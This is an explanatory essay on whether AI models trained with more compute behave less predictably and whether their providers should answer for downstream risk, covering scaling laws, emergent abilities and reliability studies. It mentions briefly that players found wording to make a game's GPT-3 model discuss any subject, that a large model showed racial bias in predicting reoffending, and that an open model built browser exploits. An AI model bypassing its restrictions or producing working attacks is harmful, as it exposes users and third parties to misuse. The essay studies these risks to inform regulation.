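# Do larger AI models behave less predictably, and should their providers answer for the risks to downstream users?

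## What the claim says and the four things "less predictable" can mean

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, translating or writing code, and that other businesses can build into their own products. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. A handful of companies make the most capable models, and a very large number of firms, public bodies and individuals rely on them.

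A common argument for regulating those few companies starts from the premise that models trained with more computing power give less predictable results. On this argument, a business that builds on such a model, or a person who uses the finished product, cannot manage the risk alone, so the company that made the model should take on the duties that nobody further down the line could fulfil. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early statement of the premise, and says that larger models "tend to be harder to characterize than smaller ones". The policy version appeared in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a brief to European lawmakers from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

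The argument uses the word "unpredictable" to connect a claim about technology to a claim about responsibility. The word can mean at least four things. They need different evidence, and there is no reason in principle why they should all get worse (or better) together as models grow.

### How a language model produces text

Most general-purpose models are language models or have one at their core. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to calculate what is likely to come next in a text. To train one, a company has it predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Further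 rounds of training reward good answers and penalise bad ones, which turns the text predictor into something like an assistant.

The company chooses the data and the training objective, but nobody writes the rule for a particular answer. The model's behaviour results from billions of small adjustments during training. Bengio and colleagues point out that the objective usually captures only part of what the developers want. For example, predicting the next word only partly overlaps with giving accurate and helpful answers.

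A trained model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a chatbot has written "With that income, your household is", and the model gives "eligible" a probability of 70% and "not" 30%. If ten people ask the same question, about three will get an answer that begins by saying the opposite of what the other seven are told. Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting usually called temperature. At the lowest temperature, the software always takes the most probable token, though tiny differences in how chips round numbers can still change which token that is when two are nearly tied. Many current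 models also write long intermediate steps before they answer, so one early random choice can change everything that follows.

### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week (604,800 seconds), that comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed for ninety days would reach roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In real training runs, chips operate below their maximum speed, so reaching the same total takes more time or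 more chips.

Two things push the total up: more parameters and more training text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

The claim at issue is about compute, but researchers often compare models by parameter count, which can rank them differently. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 400 billion parameters on only 1 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁴, less than half as much, though the model is nearly six times bigger. A newer model usually differs from an older one in its data and later training too. Training compute also leaves out the operations a model uses each time it answers a question, which are a growing source of improvement.

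### From the provider to the end user

In a hypothetical case, a large company trains a language model and sells access to it online. A firm of six people uses the model to build a benefits-advice chatbot. The firm writes instructions that restrict the chatbot to questions about benefits, connects it to a database of current rules, and builds a web page for it. A county welfare office licenses the chatbot for its website. A woman who has just started a part-time job visits the site and asks whether she will lose her food assistance.

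The large company is the *provider*. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* uses that word for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The six-person firm is a *downstream provider*, because it builds its own AI product on someone else's model. The county office is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, and the woman is an *end user*. The firm, the office and the woman are all *downstream users*. Engineers also distinguish the model, meaning the trained parameters, from the system, meaning the whole product, including its instructions, database, filters and web page.

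Chains like this exist in practice. Nava's *Introducing our pilot with Imagine LA* (2025) describes a benefits chatbot that Nava Labs built on a large language model for caseworkers at a Los Angeles nonprofit. The nonprofit Code for America is working with Anthropic on a similar tool, which runs on Claude, for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. A caseworker types in a policy question and gets a plain-language answer with sources. In Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), a member of the project stresses that the caseworker still decides eligibility. The imaginary chatbot has no caseworker between it and the woman, so only she could notice a wrong answer, and she asked because she did not know the right one.

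### Four senses of predictability

**Capability forecasting** means predicting, before anyone trains a model, what it will be able to do. The six-person firm faces this problem when it decides whether to design a feature for reading scanned pay slips around a model due next year. The provider has more money at stake, because it commits to paying for a training run before it knows the result. The evidence comes from scaling curves. Researchers train a series of smaller models, fit a formula (a *scaling law*) that predicts average error from size, data or training compute, and check whether a larger model's error matches the prediction. They can then test whether a good forecast of average error is also a good forecast of any particular skill. A bad forecast is a problem mainly until the model arrives, because the firm can then try it on some pay slips.

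**Error location** concerns which questions an existing model will get wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mostly on winding roads and another mostly in fog, so a passenger can check the route or the weather before deciding whether to get in. Two of the others fail in no pattern that a simple rule could capture. Knowing the average success rate doesn't help a passenger predict which journeys a particular car will fail on.

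The same paper turns this into a definition. Take a family of permitted predictors. Each one looks at a question and states a probability that the system will handle it correctly. Score each predictor against what then happens, and the system's unpredictability is the average penalty of the best one:

$$\text{unpredictability} = \min_{\hat{p}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - v)^2\big]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the stated probability and $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The squared gap, known as the Brier score, is one of several penalties that would do.) The important part is the "family of permitted predictors". Unpredictability in this sense is always relative to somebody's information and budget. A provider with millions of test results, a small firm with a few hundred and a claimant with a hunch are different predictors, and the same model can be fairly predictable to one of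 them and opaque to another.

The evidence comes from controlled tests in which people or other programs guess whether a model will get each question right, and researchers compare the guesses with the results. Related tests use the model's own stated confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" only in this narrower sense of whether stated confidence matches actual success.

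**Run-to-run variation** is how much the result changes when someone gives the model the same task again. The woman asks on Monday and hears that she keeps her benefits; she asks again on Thursday, in the same words, and hears that she does not. Measuring this takes repeated runs with identical inputs and settings. Rabanser and colleagues compute, for each task, the share of runs $\hat{p}$ that succeed, and score the task as $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the woman words her question differently on Thursday, that is a new input, and a wrong answer to it is a matter of error location. (Engineers often give sensitivity to wording a heading of its own, "robustness", as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) does.)

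Sampling connects these two senses. If "eligible" is the correct answer for the earlier model that puts 70% on it, the best possible predictor assigns a 70% chance to a correct answer, and its average penalty is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. More information about the question can't lower that penalty, because the remaining uncertainty comes from a random draw. Variation between runs therefore limits how well anyone can locate errors. Removing the variation removes that limit but doesn't by itself produce a good predictor.

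**Behaviour in use** concerns whether a released model does things its provider did not anticipate. People will paste eviction notices into the benefits chatbot, ask it to write to their landlord, or find wording that gets it talking about an unrelated subject. Test sets contain only the questions that somebody thought of, so the evidence has to come from incident reports, usage logs and monitoring after release. This evidence is the messiest of the four kinds, because a popular model can produce more incidents than an obscure one even if it misbehaves less often, and the number of uneventful conversations is rarely public. One also has to know what the provider expected, since a failure it documented before release is not a surprise, even if it is harmful.

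### How the senses can come apart

A bigger model could improve in one sense and get worse in another, as in this invented example. The firm tests two models on 100 benefits questions, 20 of which concern self-employed people, and runs each question many times. The smaller model gets the other 80 questions right on every run, but it gets the 20 self-employment questions right in only one run out of five. The larger model gets 95 questions right on every run and 5 wrong on every run. Those 5 are spread evenly across topics, one in every twenty questions, and nothing visible distinguishes them from the rest. The predictor in the table is a person who sees only the topic of each question.

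| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84% | 95% |
| Consistency between runs (1 = same outcome every time) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Best topic-based predictor's penalty (higher = errors harder to locate) | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| Expected wrong answers, no human check | 16 | 5 |
| Expected wrong answers once staff take all self-employment questions | 0 | 4 |

The larger model is more accurate and perfectly repeatable, but its mistakes are harder to find. Which model is safer depends on the deployer. A county office that publishes the chatbot and does nothing further should prefer the larger one. An office with staff to take the self-employment cases gets no wrong answers from the smaller model, though it must handle a fifth of the questions by hand. With the larger model, the same arrangement catches only one of the five errors. However, because the larger model's errors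 repeat on every run, anyone who tests one of those exact questions will see the error, and the firm can then correct it.

In this example, the provider may or may not have forecast the model's score. Even if it predicted the 95% to within a point before training began, it might still be unable to name any of the five questions the model would get wrong. The test doesn't measure behaviour in use, because none of the 100 questions involves an eviction notice. Real models may not follow this invented pattern. A larger model's few mistakes could instead all fall on questions that look hard, and only measurement can settle which pattern is closer to the truth.

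### Less accurate, less predictable, more dangerous

As the table shows, accuracy and predictability are different properties. A chatbot that gets every question wrong is perfectly predictable, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes of any system that always fails, and so is one that gets every question right. Between these extremes, one model can fail on known tasks and another can fail at random, yet both have the same average score. Rabanser and colleagues' main complaint about ordinary benchmarks is that they don't distinguish between these two models.

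Unpredictability is also different from danger. A chatbot that greets each visitor differently is unpredictable but harmless, while a model that competently helped with a biological weapon every time someone asked would be predictable and very dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues treat risk as the probability that a system breaks a constraint multiplied by the severity of the breach. They leave risk out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

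Danger can also grow with training compute even if predictability stays the same. Heim and Koessler argue that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more harm. That is a reason to regulate the providers of large models, and it would hold even if large models were no harder to predict than small ones. The claim about predictability therefore needs separate support, and how much it needs depends on the rule. A duty on every provider of a general-purpose model requires only the premise that such models are hard to predict. If unpredictability is the reason for placing extra duties on models above a certain amount of compute, more compute must also mean less predictability, in whichever sense the duty is meant to address.

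## Evidence from scaling curves: what can be forecast before a model is trained

*Loss*, the model's average error at predicting the next token, extrapolates best from small training runs to a large one. For each token in a text the model has not seen, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 90% gives 0.11, and 100% would give zero.

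Buyers, however, care about what a model can do rather than its loss. The six-person firm with the benefits chatbot, for example, wants to know whether next year's model will be able to read a scanned pay slip. Most of the dispute over capability forecasting is about how much an accurate forecast of loss helps answer such questions.

### The formula for average loss

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the form of scaling law that researchers use most, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022. In more familiar letters, it is

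$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is never fully predictable (many words can follow "She opened the"). The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from having too little text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from small training runs, then put in the $N$ and $D$ of the model they plan to build to forecast its loss.

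Suppose $\alpha$ were 0.3. Doubling the parameters would multiply the parameter penalty by $2^{-0.3}$, or about 0.81, and each further doubling would take off another 19% of whatever was left. The fraction is the same at every size, which is why small runs can say something about large ones. Since training compute is roughly $6ND$, a company that splits its budget well between parameters and text can also write the loss as a curve in compute alone:

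$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $C$ is training compute, $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, $a$ sets the scale and $b$ is a negative exponent.

The constants in a scaling law are easy to get wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their curves that parameters should grow much faster than training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. By then, several companies had trained large models on too little text.

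Lourie, Cho and colleagues trace much of this trouble to the small models at the bottom of the curve. For every training run, engineers must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The researchers fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of 268 million. They could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Larger models were also less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but within this range training results became more regular with size, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were less predictable.

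### Smooth loss alongside abrupt abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, accepted that loss is highly predictable but argued that particular abilities are not. They compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. Any single task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all tasks moves slowly.

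Their clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. A forecaster who had results only from the models below 6 billion would have predicted near-zero accuracy for the larger ones too.

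Their other two examples are less stark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models for writing programs, the share of generated programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase in model size.

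Scaling laws make a large training run a fairly safe investment, because a company can estimate how much general improvement its money will buy. The company therefore has good reason to build and release the model before anyone can list what it will be able to do.

Ganguli and colleagues then discuss how open-ended a language model's inputs and outputs are. People can type anything into a model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found wording that got it to discuss any subject. To show how a harmful ability could go unnoticed, the researchers tested a use they oppose, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. They gave language models of increasing size short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters,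 was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an algorithm built for the purpose.

The largest language model was also biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly flagged Black people 2.21 times as often as white people when the description included race, and 1.5 times as often when it did not. The ratio for COMPAS is 1.92.

A model's output can be surprising even when the input is fixed. When asked to say something offensive, an assistant built on the 52-billion-parameter model listed offences by other AI systems and got several details wrong. Generated text also became more toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable) as model size increased.

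The racial bias and the toxicity, however, rose smoothly with model size, so anyone who had plotted them for the smaller models could have extended the curves, as with loss. Nobody had listed the task, which is a different failure from extrapolating wrongly on a known one. This failure bears more on behaviour in use than on forecasting. It is also the best support for the remark that larger models are harder to characterise, since a model that can do more things leaves more to check. But that support consists of examples. Showing that the difficulty grows with size would require measuring, for models of several sizes, how much of their behaviour their makers had missed.

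### Emergent abilities and the dispute over metrics

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the abrupt cases a name. An ability is *emergent*, on their definition, if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. They collected dozens of examples and listed the training compute at which each one first appeared:

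| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

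The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of nearly 30,000, so there is no single amount of compute at which surprising abilities begin to appear. This complicates any law that uses compute as its trigger. The thresholds can also change. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data could bring out an ability in a smaller model.

In most of these cases, people interpreted the curve only afterwards, and no prediction is on record. The Word in Context benchmark comes closer to a real forecast that failed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame, which implied that further scaling might not help. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

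In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a deflationary explanation. The jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, they argued, and reflect no sudden change in the model. Many tests award a point only if the entire answer is correct. If an answer is ten tokens long and each token has the same independent chance $q$ of being right, the whole answer is right with probability $q^{10}$. A steady improvement in $q$ then looks like a leap:

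| Accuracy per token | All 10 tokens right | All 50 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

On a chart of whole answers, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 seems almost unable to do the task and one with 0.99 seems to have mastered it, even though the gain per token is modest. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that when the researchers scored addition by the digit, larger models got more and more of the digits right, with no sudden jump.

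Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer as well as the score, and the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They noted, though, that they could not use this to predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

### What the metric explanation leaves standing

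Partial credit is the right choice for a scientist studying how a model changes, but the county office that licensed the chatbot needs to know how often the whole answer is correct. A claimant who asks how much food assistance she will receive can't use an answer with most of the digits right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that Schaeffer and colleagues never called all-or-nothing metrics illegitimate. They argued that a jump that disappears under another metric is poor evidence of something inherently unpredictable.

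If per-token accuracy follows a smooth curve, can't the provider forecast that and then convert it? It can, but the conversion magnifies mistakes. Suppose the provider forecasts 0.99 per token and the finished model reaches 0.98, which is a very good forecast. For a ten-token answer, the success rate comes out at 82% when the provider expected 90%. For a fifty-token answer it comes out at 36% when the provider expected 61%. (Real errors are not independent, so the exact figures would differ.)

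*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probability that a model places on the wrong options. On a question with four options, a model that puts 30% on the correct one will be right if it puts 25%, 25% and 20% on the others, but wrong if it puts 40% on one of them. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting both the probability on the correct option and how the rest is divided among the particular wrong ones.

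Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) took copies of models saved at various stages of training and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. They scored the results in three ways: accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score, which penalizes squared error. Performance on all three stayed flat until the model's training loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. Loss is predictable, so anyone who knows the level at which an ability appears can estimate roughly how much compute is needed to reach it. But finding that level requires a model that has already crossed it, and no such model exists for a new ability.

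Later reviews partly support both camps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) largely agrees and adds that researchers have seen sharp transitions within a single training run, both in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The "mirage" paper is therefore right about many famous charts, but it doesn't show that abilities in general are predictable.

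### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Forecasts recorded before the result is known are better evidence than arguments about charts of past results. The best-known ones are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and concern a model that is now several generations old.

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$ to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after GPT-4's training began and without using any partial results, was very accurate.

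It then tried something closer to an ability: HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. For each problem, the *pass rate* is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{P}$ is the average over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The left-hand side is zero when every attempt succeeds and grows as attempts fail, so the equation has the same shape as a law for loss. The smaller models this time had at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. It reports that they were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main miss was on the *easiest* group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

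OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It also needed every model in the comparison to solve each remaining problem at least once in many attempts, because a curve can't be fitted to pass rates too low to measure. The method therefore works only on abilities that small models already show to some degree. It can't test an ability that is wholly absent below a certain size, as in Wei and colleagues' definition. OpenAI's success shows that some abilities can be forecast from much smaller models, but it doesn't show how many abilities are like this.

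OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance remained hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. It first reads several solved examples, in all of which the good bets happened to win and the bad bets happened to lose. It is then asked about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. A model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcome gets this one wrong.

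Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a pattern known as *inverse scaling*, and GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI doesn't record a prediction for this task, so this wasn't strictly a failed forecast, but extending the existing trend would have underestimated GPT-4's performance.

### How often a curve fits a particular task

HumanEval might be easier to forecast than most tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. They found that only 18, or 39%, were predictable, meaning that scores improved smoothly along a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On some of the other 28, larger models got worse, or got better and then worse again. Scores on the rest had no trend, had a very noisy one, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

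A task's scaling pattern could also depend on the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean scaling law in another's. The two groups had trained on some of the same text, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range.

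The BoolQ result suggests that some of the remaining 61% of tasks may still be forecastable. Some may follow a regular curve that isn't a straight line, and others may need better experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that their finding applies to current practice and that better techniques may overcome the problem.

There is some sign of that. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, work at Apple and are much more optimistic. Earlier methods usually went in two steps, from compute to loss (or something like it) and from there to the test score, so that errors in each step compounded. They went straight from compute to the score:

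$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. If accuracy is 50% and $\alpha$ is 0.2, ten times the compute would raise accuracy to about 65%, and ten times more would raise it to about 76%. The formula can also produce the S-shaped curve that many tasks show, in which progress is slow, then fast, then slow again.

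The researchers fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve well-known benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points. The error was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The apparent conflict with the 39% figure may come from differences in how the two studies tested forecasts. The Apple team used a consistent training recipe, looked at twelve popular benchmarks and extrapolated by less than a factor of ten, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated by a factor of a thousand. The Apple team also dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because scores that low are noisy. Both teams forecast abilities that had already begun to appear.

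*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns from publicly available models how to extrapolate. The network predicts later accuracy from the accuracies observed so far and the losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it was not trained on. But it needs some earlier results to extrapolate from, so it is more useful to a provider who is partway through training or has a series of similar models than to one starting afresh.

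### How chance in training affects abilities

All these methods assume that the training recipe and the amount of compute determine a model's level of ability. But training is also partly random. A number called the *seed* determines the parameters' random starting values and the order in which the training text is shuffled. Companies usually train a large model once, so they see the result of only one seed.

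In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random seeds at each size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size. But someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump, because one run happened to fail and the next happened to succeed.

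The researchers then moved closer to a real language model by using two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomly scrambled the top layer of each model 80 times and retrained each version on mixtures of news text and exam questions. With one mixture, some versions of the smaller model could answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored near zero. All 80 versions of the larger model scored at or above chance. The split in the smaller model remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the metric did not cause it.

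*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar pattern without the scrambling. It covers Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten separately initialised versions of each. Abilities appeared suddenly and unpredictably during training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task.

These results imply a limit on forecasting that no formula can remove. If a fraction $p$ of training runs acquire an ability, the best possible forecast for a single run is a probability of $p$, and its average squared error is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 when one run in ten succeeds, 0.25 when half do, and 0.09 again when nine in ten do. For any one ability, uncertainty therefore rises as models approach the size where success becomes possible and falls once nearly every run succeeds. This uncertainty comes from variation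 between separately trained models, which is different from the split of one finished model's errors into consistent and random parts. Nobody has trained dozens of copies of a leading commercial model to see whether the same pattern holds, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

### The trend across released models

Outsiders cannot fit a scaling law to a company's private training runs, but they can track the scores of the models it releases. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising linearly by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year.

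The trend line forecast a score of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174, a new record and above the trend. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the usual rate, but the score is at the upper edge of the interval. Epoch AI had also changed its scoring method since the forecast, which moved scores by about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research, and call the result "just one data point". The central estimate missed by a notable amount, but a miss of roughly this size should happen occasionally with a 90% interval.

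Extending the older line would have produced a far bigger error. At about 6 points a year from September 2024, the best model of November 2026 would have scored roughly 146. The difference of 28 points came from a change in how companies train and run their models, which a scaling law assumes will stay the same.

Like loss, the index averages over many abilities, so it is a weak guide to any one of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the index. A firm could not have predicted this from the overall score alone.

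### Whether forecasts get worse as compute grows

There is good evidence that forecasts of particular abilities are imperfect at every model size tested. None of these studies shows that the forecasts get worse with more compute, and some findings suggest the opposite. Among small models, the bigger ones were less sensitive to their settings, and the larger Qwen model gave consistent results, unlike the smaller one.

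A direct test would extrapolate by the same factor at different scales. One would predict a run of 10²¹ FLOP from runs of up to 10²⁰, then a run of 10²⁵ from runs of up to 10²⁴, and compare the errors on the same kinds of task. Krajewski and colleagues did something close to this on a small scale by varying the cutoff between the runs they fitted and the runs they predicted. On most benchmarks, the error stayed fairly low at every cutoff. But their largest run was about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Ten thousand A100 chips running at full speed for ninety days would perform about 600 times as much computation. Companies with larger models have the data for a proper test but have not published one.

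There is still a case that the largest models are harder to forecast. Today's leading models are far past the size at which success at three-digit addition is a matter of luck. But luck still matters for the abilities they can only just manage, and there are no larger models to use as evidence about those. A small provider training a model of a size that others reached two years ago can look up what those models turned out to do, while the company with the largest model has no such record. On this view, the abilities of models trained with a given number of FLOP are hard to forecast only until somebody has trained a few of them.

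Whether the leading company faces more uncertainty with each generation then depends on how many abilities are near their threshold at once, which nobody has counted. The consequences of a wrong forecast are easier to judge. In 2020, people were surprised that a model could add. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An error in forecasting that ability would matter much more than an equal error about addition, even if forecasting had become no less accurate.

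## Evidence from controlled tests: can people tell which answers a larger model will get wrong?

Buyers can measure a finished model's average score, but they still need to know which of its answers to trust. Users can avoid relying on a wrong answer by not asking questions the model is likely to fail, or by noticing the mistake when they read the reply. The model can also prevent the error by declining to answer.

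Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested all three in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. No other paper comes as close to the claim that larger models are less predictable, but it is now dated because the 32 models it covers are from 2020 to 2023.

### How the *Nature* study measured reliability

Ten of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA and twelve to BLOOM, which was built by BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. The smallest took 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The largest with a published figure, LLaMA-2-70b, took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4. Some models were *raw*, meaning only pre-trained, while others were *tuned*, meaning their makers had trained them further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

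The researchers gave every model five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering multiple-choice science questions, and rearranging information (shortening the talks in a conference agenda, for instance). Each question came in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on sources such as textbooks and exams. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the study provides little evidence about variation between repeated runs. A program graded the roughly 4.2 million answers.

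The researchers ran a survey to find out which questions people consider hard. They then looked for a simple feature of each task that matched people's expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and used it to score every question from 0 to 100. The score is the percentage of people the participants would expect to get the question wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and "ngiotuq" scores 50.

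This test used three outcomes, *correct*, *incorrect* and *avoidant*, while most tests only mark answers right or wrong. An avoidant reply may be a refusal, an admission of not knowing, or text that isn't an answer.

The study measures *difficulty concordance*, the degree to which a model's failures fall on the questions that people find hard. It is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, and low when success declines only gradually as difficulty rises. A user of a perfectly concordant model would only have to learn the level of difficulty at which it starts to fail.

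*Prompting stability* is the chance that a result stays the same when the question is worded differently. For correct answers, the formula is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{correct again} \mid \text{correct}) + P(\text{not correct again} \mid \text{not correct})\big]$$

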